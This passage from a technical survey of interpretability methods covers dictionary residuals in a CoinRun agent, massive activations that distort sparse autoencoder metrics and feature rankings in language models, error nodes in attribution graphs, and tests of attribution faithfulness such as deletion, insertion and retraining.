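Robust methods protect the directions for ordinary features but can leave outliers with larger residuals, which is a disadvantage when explaining an unusual frame.

Experiments on photographs show the same trade-off. Fogel, Geissler and Luta (2025), in *The Target Polish*, placed white rectangles on photographs of 40 people's faces and compared each reconstruction with the original photographs. The relative error was 0.41 for ordinary NMF, 0.31 for a version that gives poorly fitted pixels much less weight, and 0.17 for their own method. A lower error means less of the rectangle appears in the reconstruction, so more of it must be in the residual. The choice of weights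 matters, since a milder weighting scheme reduced the error only from 0.414 to 0.408.

The gains can also be small. When Díaz and colleagues corrupted 12.5% of the pixels in two sets of face photographs, the L2,1 norm reduced the error from 0.227 to 0.208 on one set and from 0.254 to 0.242 on the other. But on the second set, it also reduced the accuracy of grouping the reconstructed photographs by person from 21.0% to 14.9%. Ordinary NMF started from a more carefully chosen initial guess, which may explain some of this difference.

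Measuring each entry's absolute error separately is another robust option, but it can suppress features when most of the data are zero. For example, if the row (3, 0, 0) is approximated by a multiple of the direction (1, 1, 1), the best multiple is 1 under squared error but 0 under absolute error. Seraghiti, Dubrulle and colleagues (2026) found in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization in the Component-Wise L1 Norm for Sparse Data* that sparse data lead to sparser factors under this measure, and they proposed giving less weight to errors where the data are zero. This could matter for CoinRun, because splitting attributions by sign makes at least half of the entries zero.

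### Other ways to account for an outlier

An analyst who wants the dictionary to cover unusual frames could give them more weight. In the example, multiplying the outlier's squared error by five raises its contribution from 25 to 125, so the dictionary uses a direction for it. But the number of directions stays the same, so the ordinary feature moves into the residual. Reweighting also cannot help with a frame missing from the sample.

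Adding a direction avoids this exchange, but the new direction may not go to the outlier. If NMF had also left out an ordinary feature that appears in 3% of the frames at size 1, that feature would contribute 60 to the error and get the next direction before an outlier of size 5. In CoinRun, 32 one-hot directions would remove the residual but would not compress the channels. Even much larger dictionaries, such as sparse autoencoders for language models, leave residuals.

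A third approach is to fit outliers separately. Xiong, Chen and Schneider (2011), in *Direct Robust Matrix Factorization*, approximate the data with a small number of directions plus a limited number of outliers, and use the result to detect anomalies. This keeps the outliers from distorting the ordinary directions and identifies the unusual cases. An analyst could then collect similar frames and fit a second dictionary to them. With only one unusual frame, however, a new direction could reproduce the frame's attribution at a position perfectly without showing what the direction represents. Finding that out would require other frames with the same pattern.

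For CoinRun, the most useful first step would be to search the agent's play for more frames with large residuals. If those frames share a pattern, a second dictionary could describe it without changing the original four directions.

### A small residual can have a large effect

When a dictionary describes activations, the size of the residual may not reflect its effect on the output. Suppose the output is 0.1a₁ + 0.1a₂ + 10a₃ and the activations are (5, 4, 0.2). A dictionary that covers only the first two channels leaves a residual of (0, 0, 0.2), which accounts for about 0.1% of the sum of squared activations. But the third channel contributes 2 of the output's 2.9, so replacing the activations with their reconstruction would lower the output to 0.9.

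Factoring the attributions reduces this problem because they are in the same units as the output. With a zero baseline, the attributions in this example are (0.5, 0.4, 2), and the same dictionary leaves a residual of 2. In a nonlinear network, though, removing the activations behind a residual may change the output by more or less than the residual.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, address the problem in image classifiers by adding the network's predictions to the NMF objective. Let A be the activations, UWᵀ their reconstruction and h the last part of the network. FACE minimizes

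½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

The first term is the usual squared error. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the reconstruction's class probabilities differ from the original ones and is zero when they match. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The researchers compared FACE with CRAFT and an earlier NMF method called ICE, using 25 concepts for each. The table gives their results for the ResNet-34 classifier on ImageNet. The deletion and insertion scores here rank whole concepts instead of pixels, and higher is better for both.

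| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.908 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.932 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.969 |

ICE had the smallest reconstruction error but changed the predictions most, while FACE had the largest error but changed them least. FACE's advantage was clearer on a second classifier, MobileNetV2, where its divergence was 0.221, compared with 0.400 for CRAFT and 0.469 for ICE. Reconstruction can also change which class the network predicts. When the network received CRAFT's reconstructed activations for train images it had originally classified correctly, its accuracy fell to 40%. With FACE's reconstructions, accuracy stayed at 100% for every class tested.

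FACE's objective directly penalizes KL divergence, so the deletion and insertion scores are stronger evidence than a low divergence that its concepts matter to the network. The divergence also gives only a loose guarantee, because under the inequality that Bhusal and colleagues cite, an average of 0.220 still allows up to a third of the probability to move between classes. Raising λ too far made the concepts less faithful on ImageNet and on COCO, another set of photographs.

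FACE may not do much better on rare inputs. Its objective covers a whole set of images, so one unusual image can still have little influence on it. Bhusal and colleagues also averaged their results over images that the network classified correctly, and Fel and colleagues warn that selecting only such images can hide important failures. The CoinRun hallucinations were failures of this kind. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people find FACE's concepts easier to understand.

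### Interpreting a large residual

A large residual means that the named features do not account for much of the attribution on that input, but it does not show why. The input may contain something new, or an interaction may have given attribution to channels that usually have little. The dictionary may also have too few directions, or the attributions may be inaccurate because the integration was too coarse.

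A residual share of 30% may be normal for one dictionary and unusual for another, so an analyst should first compare it with the shares for ordinary inputs that were not used to fit the dictionary. In a layer as small as CoinRun's, the analyst can then list the residual for each channel. If one channel accounts for most of it, the dictionary is probably missing a single feature, and patches of other frames that strongly activate the channel may show what that feature is. If the residual is spread over many channels, an interaction or numerical error is more likely, and recomputing the attributions with more integration steps would help tell these apart.

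Some errors do not appear in the residual. In the hallucination frame, the crouching agent activated the buzzsaw detector, which already had a named direction, so even a dictionary that left no residual would have labelled the agent as a buzzsaw.

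## How do outlier activations distort attribution in language models?

In CoinRun, unusual frames were rare, so a dictionary fitted to ordinary play left much of the attribution for those frames in the residual. In language models, by contrast, almost any text produces a few activations far larger than the rest, and a dictionary that minimizes squared error fits these first. The residual then looks tiny even when the dictionary misses a large part of the other activations.

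### Massive activations and attention sinks

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of activations for each one. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, which is unrelated to the dictionary residual.

A massive activation is a value in the residual stream that is far larger than the rest and confined to a few dimensions and tokens. Earlier studies, summarised in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026), found that these values can be thousands of times the median and occur in the same few dimensions whatever the input, most often at the first token. They also found that the values appear within the first few layers and then stay almost constant, and that setting just the largest few to zero makes the model collapse.

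Massive activations are closely linked to attention sinks, tokens that receive a great deal of attention but carry little information. Each of a layer's several attention heads gives every token weights, which must sum to one, over the tokens it can read from. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a common explanation for sinks is that a head must still put its weight somewhere when no token is relevant. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. Massive activations help draw attention to the tokens where they occur.

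### How a sparse autoencoder describes an activation

The usual dictionary for a language model is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, write it as two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the residual stream at one token, x̂ is its reconstruction and σ is a nonlinear function. The vector f holds one coefficient for each feature, and each column of W_dec is a feature's direction. As in NMF, the coefficients cannot be negative. But the directions can have negative entries, and there are many more directions than dimensions in x. Only a few features are active at each token. In a TopK SAE, for example, σ keeps the k largest positive scores and sets the rest to zero.

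Researchers can then attribute the model's output to the features instead of the raw activations. They can use integrated gradients from a baseline where every coefficient is zero, or set one coefficient to zero and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

### The dominance factor

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on ten language models, usually at the middle layer and with 64 active features per token. They found that massive activations distort both the usual measure of an SAE's quality and the usual ranking of its features.

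The measure of quality is the share of variance the SAE explains. Suppose 1% of tokens have a value of 100 in one dimension and all other tokens have 0. The variance in that dimension is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99. If the other dimensions have a total variance of 3, that one dimension holds 99/102, or 97%, of the variance. That dimension is then the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. An SAE that reconstructed this direction perfectly and captured none of the others would explain 97% of the variance.

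To derive the general relation, let w be the first principal component's share of the variance. Let U be the share of all variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, U₁ the same share within the first component, and U₂ the same share within everything else. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared errors add up:

U = w · U₁ + (1 − w) · U₂

The SAEs rebuilt the first component almost exactly. It accounted for less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term is close to zero and

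U₂ / U ≈ 1 / (1 − w)

Delisle and Tan call this ratio the dominance factor. When w is 0.97, it is about 33, so an SAE that appears to miss 0.5% of the variance actually misses about 17% of the variance outside the first component. The approximation was within 0.2% of the measured ratio. The table lists five of the models.

| Model | First component's share of variance | Variance explained | Variance missed outside the first component | Measured ratio |
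|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 891.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.58% | 95.33% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The usual score can rank SAEs in the wrong order. Of the five SAEs, Qwen's scores best and Gemma-2-9B's scores worst, but Qwen's misses the most outside the first component.

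Many published dictionaries largely avoid this problem. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the median ratio was 1.02 to 1.05. OpenAI rescales every activation before encoding it, and for one of its dictionaries the ratio was 1.03 after rescaling but 10.9 in the original units. For Qwen Scope the median was 98.8, but it fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan excluded the roughly 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations. Qwen Scope's developers had also excluded extreme activations during training.

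### Important features that do not recur

Delisle and Tan also trained several SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds. They counted a feature as shared if another SAE had a feature pointing in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They then ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one from the reconstruction.

In GPT-2, the most important features recurred less often than random ones, contrary to what one would expect. An average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another SAE run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The language model was the same each time, so this instability came entirely from the SAE, not from retraining the network.

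The cause is that an SAE can rebuild a single direction in many ways. Let v be the first principal component and u any direction perpendicular to it. Consider two features with the directions

d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u and d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u

If the activation is 100v, giving each feature a coefficient of 100 rebuilds it exactly, because the two u parts cancel. Removing the first feature leaves 50v − 87u. The original activation had no u component, so introducing such a large one can badly disrupt later layers. Both features therefore look important, although the model never used u here. Another training run could use a different perpendicular direction in place of u. Its features would have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with these, so they would not count as shared.

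Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside the first component. This left the reconstruction of the first component intact, yet it caused 88–100% of the original damage in four of the models where the effect was strong. In Llama-3.1-8B it caused 71%, so cancellation explains less of the damage there. The features responsible make up about 1% of each dictionary and are most active at the tokens with massive activations. At those tokens, about 63 of the 64 active features in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B pointed partly along the first component.

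The TopK rule permits this because it limits how many features are active but not how large their coefficients are. In the example, the two coefficients sum to 200, whereas a single feature along v would need only 100. Adding a penalty on the sum of the coefficients raised the proportion of GPT-2's top 50 features shared between runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, with less than a 1% change in sparsity or reconstruction error. But the number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, so the penalty did not replace them with a single aligned feature. It seems to work mainly by making different runs produce similar features.

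### Are the Gemma models unaffected?

The first component is least dominant in the two Gemma models, where the ranking by removal worked as hoped. Each figure in the table is the percentage of features shared with another run. "Bypass" means that Delisle and Tan removed the first component before training the SAE.

| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 by removal | Top 50 by removal, with bypass | Top 50 by integrated gradients | Top 50 by integrated gradients, with bypass |
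|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 96.0 |
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 73.0 | 7.0 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 94.5 | 11.0 | 96.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 93.5 | 34.0 | 86.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 31.0 | 88.0 |

The Gemma models were affected when features were ranked by integrated gradients. Their top 50 features recurred less often than features in the dictionary as a whole, and bypass helped a great deal. Without bypass, some of the integrated gradients for Qwen and Gemma-2-9B failed the researchers' convergence checks, so those two figures are less certain. The Gemma-2-2B figure does not have this problem.

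Part of the instability also depends on using zero as the replacement value. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's active values with other active values of the same feature, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without a bypass, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. Leaving the first token out of the loss also raised GPT-2's figure, from 5.5% to 70%. Whether this helps depends on where the massive activations are. Excluding the first token reduces the first component's share of variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

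### Removing the first component before training

With bypass, Delisle and Tan subtract the first component, and the SAE reconstructs only the remainder. They then add the component back to the reconstruction so that the language model still receives it. In the models where the top features had recurred less often than average, the proportion of the top 50 features that were shared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

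The other gains were large mainly in Qwen-2.5-7B, where bypass reduced the error outside the first component by 33.9% and the harm from replacing the model's activations with their reconstruction by 44%. In the other models given the same tests, the error fell by 0.8–4.9% and the harm by 0.6–10.6%. Bypass also left the reproducibility of the whole dictionary at 44–68%, so massive activations explain why the top-ranked features fail to recur, but not why so many other features also fail to.

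An analyst with an existing SAE can exclude features aligned with the first component from the ranking. This excluded 0.7–3.9% of features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred. In GPT-2, removing one of the new top features had, on average, about a seventh of the effect of removing one of the old ones, which suggests that most of the old features' apparent importance came from broken cancellations.

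Reproducible features are not necessarily useful, so Delisle and Tan also tried to change the model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five features from each ranking's top 50. With the original rankings, they never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With bypass, the success rates were 7.1%, 37.5% and 2.0%, respectively. Qwen had the largest gain in reproducibility but the smallest gain in this test. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was 64–65% with either ranking.

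### Features that respond to a token's length

Massive activations affect only a few per cent of tokens, but a milder form of the problem is more widespread. An SAE normally scores a feature by the inner product of its encoder direction with the activation. If the encoder direction has length 1, this equals the activation's length times the cosine of the angle between them. Long activations therefore get high scores even when they match the feature poorly. But most modern language models rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, which removes most of the information about length. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) reports that swapping the directions of two tokens' activations in Qwen3-8B changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

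They replaced the inner product with the score

s = eᵇ · ‖x‖ᵃ · cos(x, d) + c

where d is the feature's encoder direction and a, b and c are learned. With a = 1 this is the usual inner product, up to a constant factor, and with a = 0 length has no effect. Take a token of length 10 with a cosine of 0.3 and another of length 2 with a cosine of 0.9. The inner products are 3 and 1.8, so the poorly matched token scores higher. With a = 0.26, the value that training chose when all features shared one exponent, the scores are about 0.55 and 1.08 before scaling by eᵇ, and the order reverses. When each feature had its own exponent, none exceeded 0.5.

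The two kinds of SAE explained the same share of variance, about 77%, but learned very different features. Most features in the standard SAE had no counterpart in the other, and 86% of those features' activations occurred on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. On these tokens, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals. The overall variance explained didn't reflect this failure, just as it doesn't reflect errors outside a dominant first component.

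Naihin and Stambler tested whether single features matched concepts that people recognise by using the best feature for each of eight classification tasks. Average accuracy rose from 0.667 with the standard SAE to 0.813 with the new score. Removing features was also more selective with the new score. For the largest sets removed, the effect on the intended concept was 21.8 times the side effects, compared with 1.4 times for the standard SAE. An ablation in the standard SAE could therefore credit a feature with effects that have little to do with its label.

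The advantage is not universal. The standard SAE was 3.5 percentage points better at classifying sentiment, and the gain on Gemma-2-2B was only 3.4 points. The new score also lost its advantage at deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm, an older form of rescaling. Another language model judged about 20% of the features in each SAE to be interpretable. The features that respond to length may thus carry information that the eight tasks do not measure.

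### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Even a good dictionary leaves out some of the activation, and attribution graphs show this remainder. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each graph traces one output back through active features to the tokens of the prompt.

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers, the parts that process each token separately. A feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones. The strength of an edge between two features is the first feature's activation times the weight connecting it to the second. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed, which makes the direct effects between features linear.

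At each layer and token, an error node holds the difference between the true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. Adding the error nodes back makes the graph's output match the model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the output. Without this correction, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model reproduced the model's next token on only about half of a set of test prompts. Its average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for Haiku.

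Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced backwards stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues measure the loss with two scores. The completeness score is roughly the share of important nodes' inputs that does not come from error nodes. It is unrelated to the completeness property of integrated gradients. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt. For one example prompt, the scores were as follows.

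| Dictionary (10 million features) | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Even with the better dictionary, 39% of the influence on this output started at error nodes. The replacement scores differ much more than the completeness scores because losses compound along a path. If a fifth of every node's input came from error nodes, only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence would remain after three steps. On another example prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. As a rough check, 0.8^2.3 is 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 is 0.40, close to the replacement scores in the table.

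The researchers remove minor nodes to make the graphs legible, so the versions people read explain less than the full graphs. In one example, the completeness score fell from 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes to 0.70 for the default version with 55 nodes.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out effects that matter for massive activations. If such an activation works mainly by drawing attention to the first token or by changing the rescaling factor, the graph takes that effect as given instead of attributing it to any feature.

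### Better coefficients, worse predictions

Since error nodes have no incoming edges, an attribution graph also leaves out how the error changes when someone alters an earlier feature. Li (2026) shows in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* that this change can be large. Using TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models, Li removed one feature at the earlier layer and predicted the new coefficients at the next.

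Like attribution patching, a standard graph estimates how each next-layer score will change, but it keeps the set of active features fixed. In five public pairs of SAEs, removing a single feature changed which next-layer features were active in 74–89% of cases. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's score and then applies the TopK rule again. On the main pair, this reduced the median error in the predicted change from 0.739 to 0.121 of the true change.

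Li then put the predicted coefficients back into the model to predict how removing the feature would change the model's preference for the correct verb form. The margin graph's average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

For example, suppose three features have perpendicular directions A, B and C, the activation is 5A + 3B + 2.9C, and the SAE keeps the two largest scores. The SAE's reconstruction is 5A + 3B, and the residual is 2.9C. An intervention then changes the activation slightly, to 5A + 2.8B + 3C. The SAE now keeps A and C, so B's coefficient drops from 3 to 0 and C's rises from 0 to 3. The residual shifts from 2.9C to 2.8B, which almost cancels these two changes.

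The margin graph predicts the new coefficients correctly, but Li's test combined them with the old residual. In this example, that gives 5A + 3C + 2.9C = 5A + 5.9C, which is far from the true activation. The standard graph wrongly keeps B active, but its prediction of 5A + 2.8B + 2.9C is almost right. In the public SAEs, the jumps from features switching on or off were typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the model's own change in activation.

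The output test covered one grammatical task and one pair of SAEs in a 70-million-parameter model. TopK selection also makes the jumps unusually large. In a pair of SAEs that kept every positive score, the features that switched on or off accounted for very little of the change. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders use a third selection rule, so the size of the effect in their graphs is unknown. But for any dictionary, the activation is the reconstruction plus the residual, so a prediction of the output has to include changes in both.

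### Artefacts or working parts?

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations are only a by-product of training. If they are, an analyst might be tempted to delete them before computing attributions. Those who consider them artefacts point out that changes to the attention mechanism can shrink them with little or no loss of performance. Others argue that attention sinks do something useful, such as preventing information from different tokens from mixing too much.

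Vemula tested the artefact view by training models with 160 million and 290 million parameters. Each model's residual stream was split into a scratch stream that layers could overwrite and a protected stream that they could only add to. The model computed its output from the protected stream. An outlier still appeared in the protected stream, although massive activations should have been unnecessary there if they arise because one stream has to do both jobs. In the larger model, the outlier dimension was 3.4 times as strong at the first token as on average, and 7.0 times as large as the median dimension, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model.

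The experiment only weakly supports Vemula's conclusion that the outliers have a function. The protected stream receives its content from the scratch stream through a learned map that starts out as an exact copy. The outlier was in the same dimension of both streams, so it may simply have been carried over. The standard model's outlier was also no stronger at the first token than elsewhere, unlike the massive activations researchers usually describe. A third model, which normalized the vectors that attention compares, had a ratio of 6.8 instead of 28.3 and performed about as well.

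There is better evidence that models already trained with massive activations depend on them. Models collapse when researchers set these activations to zero. Delisle and Tan removed whole groups of features aligned with the first component. Removing only the part along that component raised Qwen-2.5-7B's loss by 6.1, from a normal level of about 2.5, while removing only the rest raised it by 0.7. In Llama-3.1-8B the increases were 2.1 and 0.6. In GPT-2, removing the rest had the larger effect, raising the loss by 1.3 compared with 0.8. So in at least two models the first component matters a great deal, even though its division among individual features is arbitrary.

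Sun, Stolfo and colleagues reached a compatible result for features active on more than a tenth of tokens, some of which rebuild the first component. When they removed these features' directions from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE, very few frequent features appeared. The frequent features therefore reflect something in the model rather than an accident of SAE training.

In image models, a change of architecture can remove most of the problem. In DINOv2, an image model with the same basic design as a language model, the first component holds 96.2% of the variance across image patches. Adding registers, extra tokens that do not correspond to any part of the image, reduced this to about 4% and almost closed the gap between the two measures of error. The outliers may also matter less in image models. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma,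 Rufail and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the five most active features at outlier patches in a small DINOv2 model changed its representations by only 0.31%. Removing register features from a version with registers changed them by 48.17%, but removing the five least active features had almost the same effect as removing the five most active, so this figure is weak evidence about individual features.

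How to explain a model that already has massive activations is a separate question from whether future models need them. Deleting the activations would change the computation that the attribution is supposed to describe. Bypass avoids this by passing the first component through unchanged, but it leaves that component with no features to explain it. An analyst who uses bypass should therefore report the component's attribution separately, much as the CoinRun interface displays the dictionary residual.

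## How can an attribution be tested against what the network does?

An analyst can test an attribution by changing the input, the activations inside the network, the training data or the game that produces the images, and observing how the output responds. These changes test different things, so an attribution can pass one test and fail another.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test described earlier replaces the top-ranked features with a baseline value, and the insertion test restores them. The score for each is usually the average output over the steps. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. For example, let F = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero. Deleting the features from most to least important gives outputs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, which average 2.75. The reverse order gives 7, 6, 4 and 0, which average 4.25.

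A good score shows that the top-ranked features control the output along one sequence of altered images, and the choice of baseline determines that sequence. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 classifier and found that the methods' deletion ranking depended heavily on the baseline.

The way a test perturbs the features can change which attribution method does best, even in a linear model. For F = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 5), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so gradient times input ranks the features correctly. But random noise added to x₁ changes the output three times as much as the same noise added to x₂, which favours the plain gradient. Picard and colleagues show that, in general, a zero baseline favours integrated gradients and gradient times input, while a noise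 baseline favours plain and smoothed gradients.

Insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings across 11 baselines, but this doesn't show that they are right. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images that were unlike the training data, as measured by the network's own features. Most of the deletion score came from more normal images. Insertion may therefore mainly favor methods that quickly bring an unusual image's features close to those of the training data.

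No existing baseline solved the problem, because those that removed more information also produced stranger images. Filling in the deleted parts with a generative model can fail too. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator may replace deleted snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead optimised an image so that the activations entering the network's last layer were close to zero. This gave a better compromise, but each network needs its own baseline image.

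### Interventions on internal features

A map can also score well by producing the output through a different part of the network. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, showed this by optimising maps directly for the insertion score. On ImageNet, their maps scored 0.729 for VGG16 and 0.849 for ResNet50, while the best existing methods scored 0.487 and 0.566. But the same optimisation also made an all-black image produce the requested class for 94.7% of targets on VGG16 and 97.1% on ResNet50.

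They then tested whether the maps relied on the channels behind the original prediction. For each unaltered image, they set channels in a late layer to zero, one at a time, until the predicted probability had halved. They repeated the insertion test with those channels still at zero. The optimised maps retained 79% of their score on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50. Existing methods in the main comparison retained 36–42% on VGG16 and 38–46% on ResNet50.

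Removing the same number of random channels left the scores almost unchanged, so the drop was specific to the chosen channels. The CoinRun weight edits were also interventions on internal features, but they had no published control of this kind.

Setting channels to zero can create activations that the network does not normally produce. Replacing the channels with their averages did not reliably solve this, because it sometimes raised the insertion score. The test was also less informative on a vision transformer, where it masked image patches instead of channels. The optimised maps retained 45% of their score there, about the same as two existing methods.

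Deletion and insertion tests can also contradict each other. In the same ImageNet comparison, integrated gradients had the best deletion score on both networks and the worst insertion score, so a study that reported only one score could have ranked the method first or last, depending on which one it used.

### Removing features and retraining

Deleting features from an image may lower the network's output because information is missing or because the altered image is unlike the training images. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove and retrain (ROAR) to separate these causes. It removes the highest-ranked features from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the attributions identified the important features, accuracy should fall sharply. Many popular methods did no better than random removal.

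Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace part of this result to the signs of the attributions. Ranking features from highest to lowest attribution puts strongly negative ones last, so they remain in the input after the removal, and they can carry a lot of information about the class.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and foxes, and pointed ears are visible in 40% of the cat images and 80% of the fox images. Ears are then evidence for a fox, with positive attribution in fox images and negative attribution in cat images. Before removal, one in three images with visible ears shows a cat. ROAR deletes the ears from the fox images but leaves them in the cat images, so afterwards visible ears always mean a cat. The removal has made ears a stronger clue to the class, and the retrained network can use it.

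The paper's alternative, keep and retrain, removes the lowest-ranked features first, so a good attribution should leave accuracy high. The table gives accuracies (%) from the extended version (2025) for networks retrained on 10% of the pixels. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Pixels kept | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6 | 63.3 | 60.2 |
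| Integrated gradients, lowest-ranked (ROAR) | 97.0 | 79.5 | 60.7 |
| Integrated gradients, highest-ranked | 99.0 | 83.9 | 72.0 |
| SmoothGrad, lowest-ranked (ROAR) | 89.3 | 84.2 | 65.9 |
| SmoothGrad, highest-ranked | 97.3 | 83.5 | 62.7 |
| Gradient, lowest-ranked (ROAR) | 88.9 | 74.1 | 62.2 |
| Gradient, highest-ranked | 94.4 | 72.6 | 60.4 |

For integrated gradients, keeping the highest-ranked pixels gave 2.0, 4.3 and 11.3 percentage points more accuracy than keeping the lowest-ranked, and 20.4, 20.5 and 11.8 points more than keeping randomly selected pixels. But for the other two methods, the lowest-ranked pixels were slightly more useful than the highest-ranked on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10. When the highest-ranked pixels were kept on CIFAR-10, integrated gradients also beat SmoothGrad by less than the variation between training runs.

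Keep and retrain does not penalise a map for omitting a redundant feature, and the shape of the kept region may reveal the class even if the pixels inside it do not. Cai and colleagues judge the tests partly by whether integrated gradients rank first, as they expect from theory. Their removal step uses the same baseline as integrated gradients, which could favour that method.

Retraining the whole network also produces a different network from the one under study. To stay closer to the original, Cai and colleagues retrained only the final layer on a tenth of the data, which was also about 100 times faster. In this test, integrated gradients separated important from unimportant pixels well on ResNet50 but hardly at all on SwinT, a transformer.

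One suggested cause is cancellation along the path. For (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output and its gradient are zero all along the straight line, so both attributions are zero, but setting either feature to zero raises the output to 1. Adding noise to points on the path greatly improved the results on SwinT, which fits this explanation but does not rule out saturation.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

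For game-playing agents, researchers can change the game situation itself and let the game draw a normal image of it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used this approach in an early critique of saliency maps, which are heat maps of the regions that most affect an agent's output. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experiments.

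In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Saliency was high around a gap in the wall, which led to a popular claim that the agent had learned to aim for gaps. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks and the gap sideways. If the agent recognised gaps in general, the saliency should have moved with the gap and stayed about as strong. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right.

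In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Changing the displayed score in four ways reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, yet the saliency on the score hardly changed. The agent depended on the score, but the strength of the saliency did not indicate how much a given change would affect the reward. Enemies' distance from the player and their saliency had no consistent relation over 1,000 frames, so the claim that nearby enemies were more salient failed even before any intervention.

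These experiments tested the researchers' interpretations of the maps more than whether the maps were calculated correctly. A network may respond to a gap only in certain places, and then a map that changes with the gap's position is correct. Changing the game can also have unintended effects. For example, moving a CoinRun buzzsaw may make the jump harder, so a change in value might not reflect how well the network detects buzzsaws.

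### Positive controls and matched nulls

A test can return a plausible number even when it can't detect the effect it is meant to detect. A positive control checks for this by running the test on a case where the effect should be present. A null shows what the test returns for random cases, and a matched null uses random cases with the same size or statistical spread as the real one. The random channels in Zhang and McMillan's experiment were a null matched for number.

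*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a test on the language model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct that measured how much of a direction lay within a three-dimensional subspace related to moral content, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the token where the model decides whether to refuse a request, moral directions that had not been used to construct the subspace scored 0.40–0.47. These directions should have scored high, but they fell below 0.557, the 95th percentile for matched random directions. A low score for another direction at that token is therefore not evidence that the direction is unrelated to moral content.

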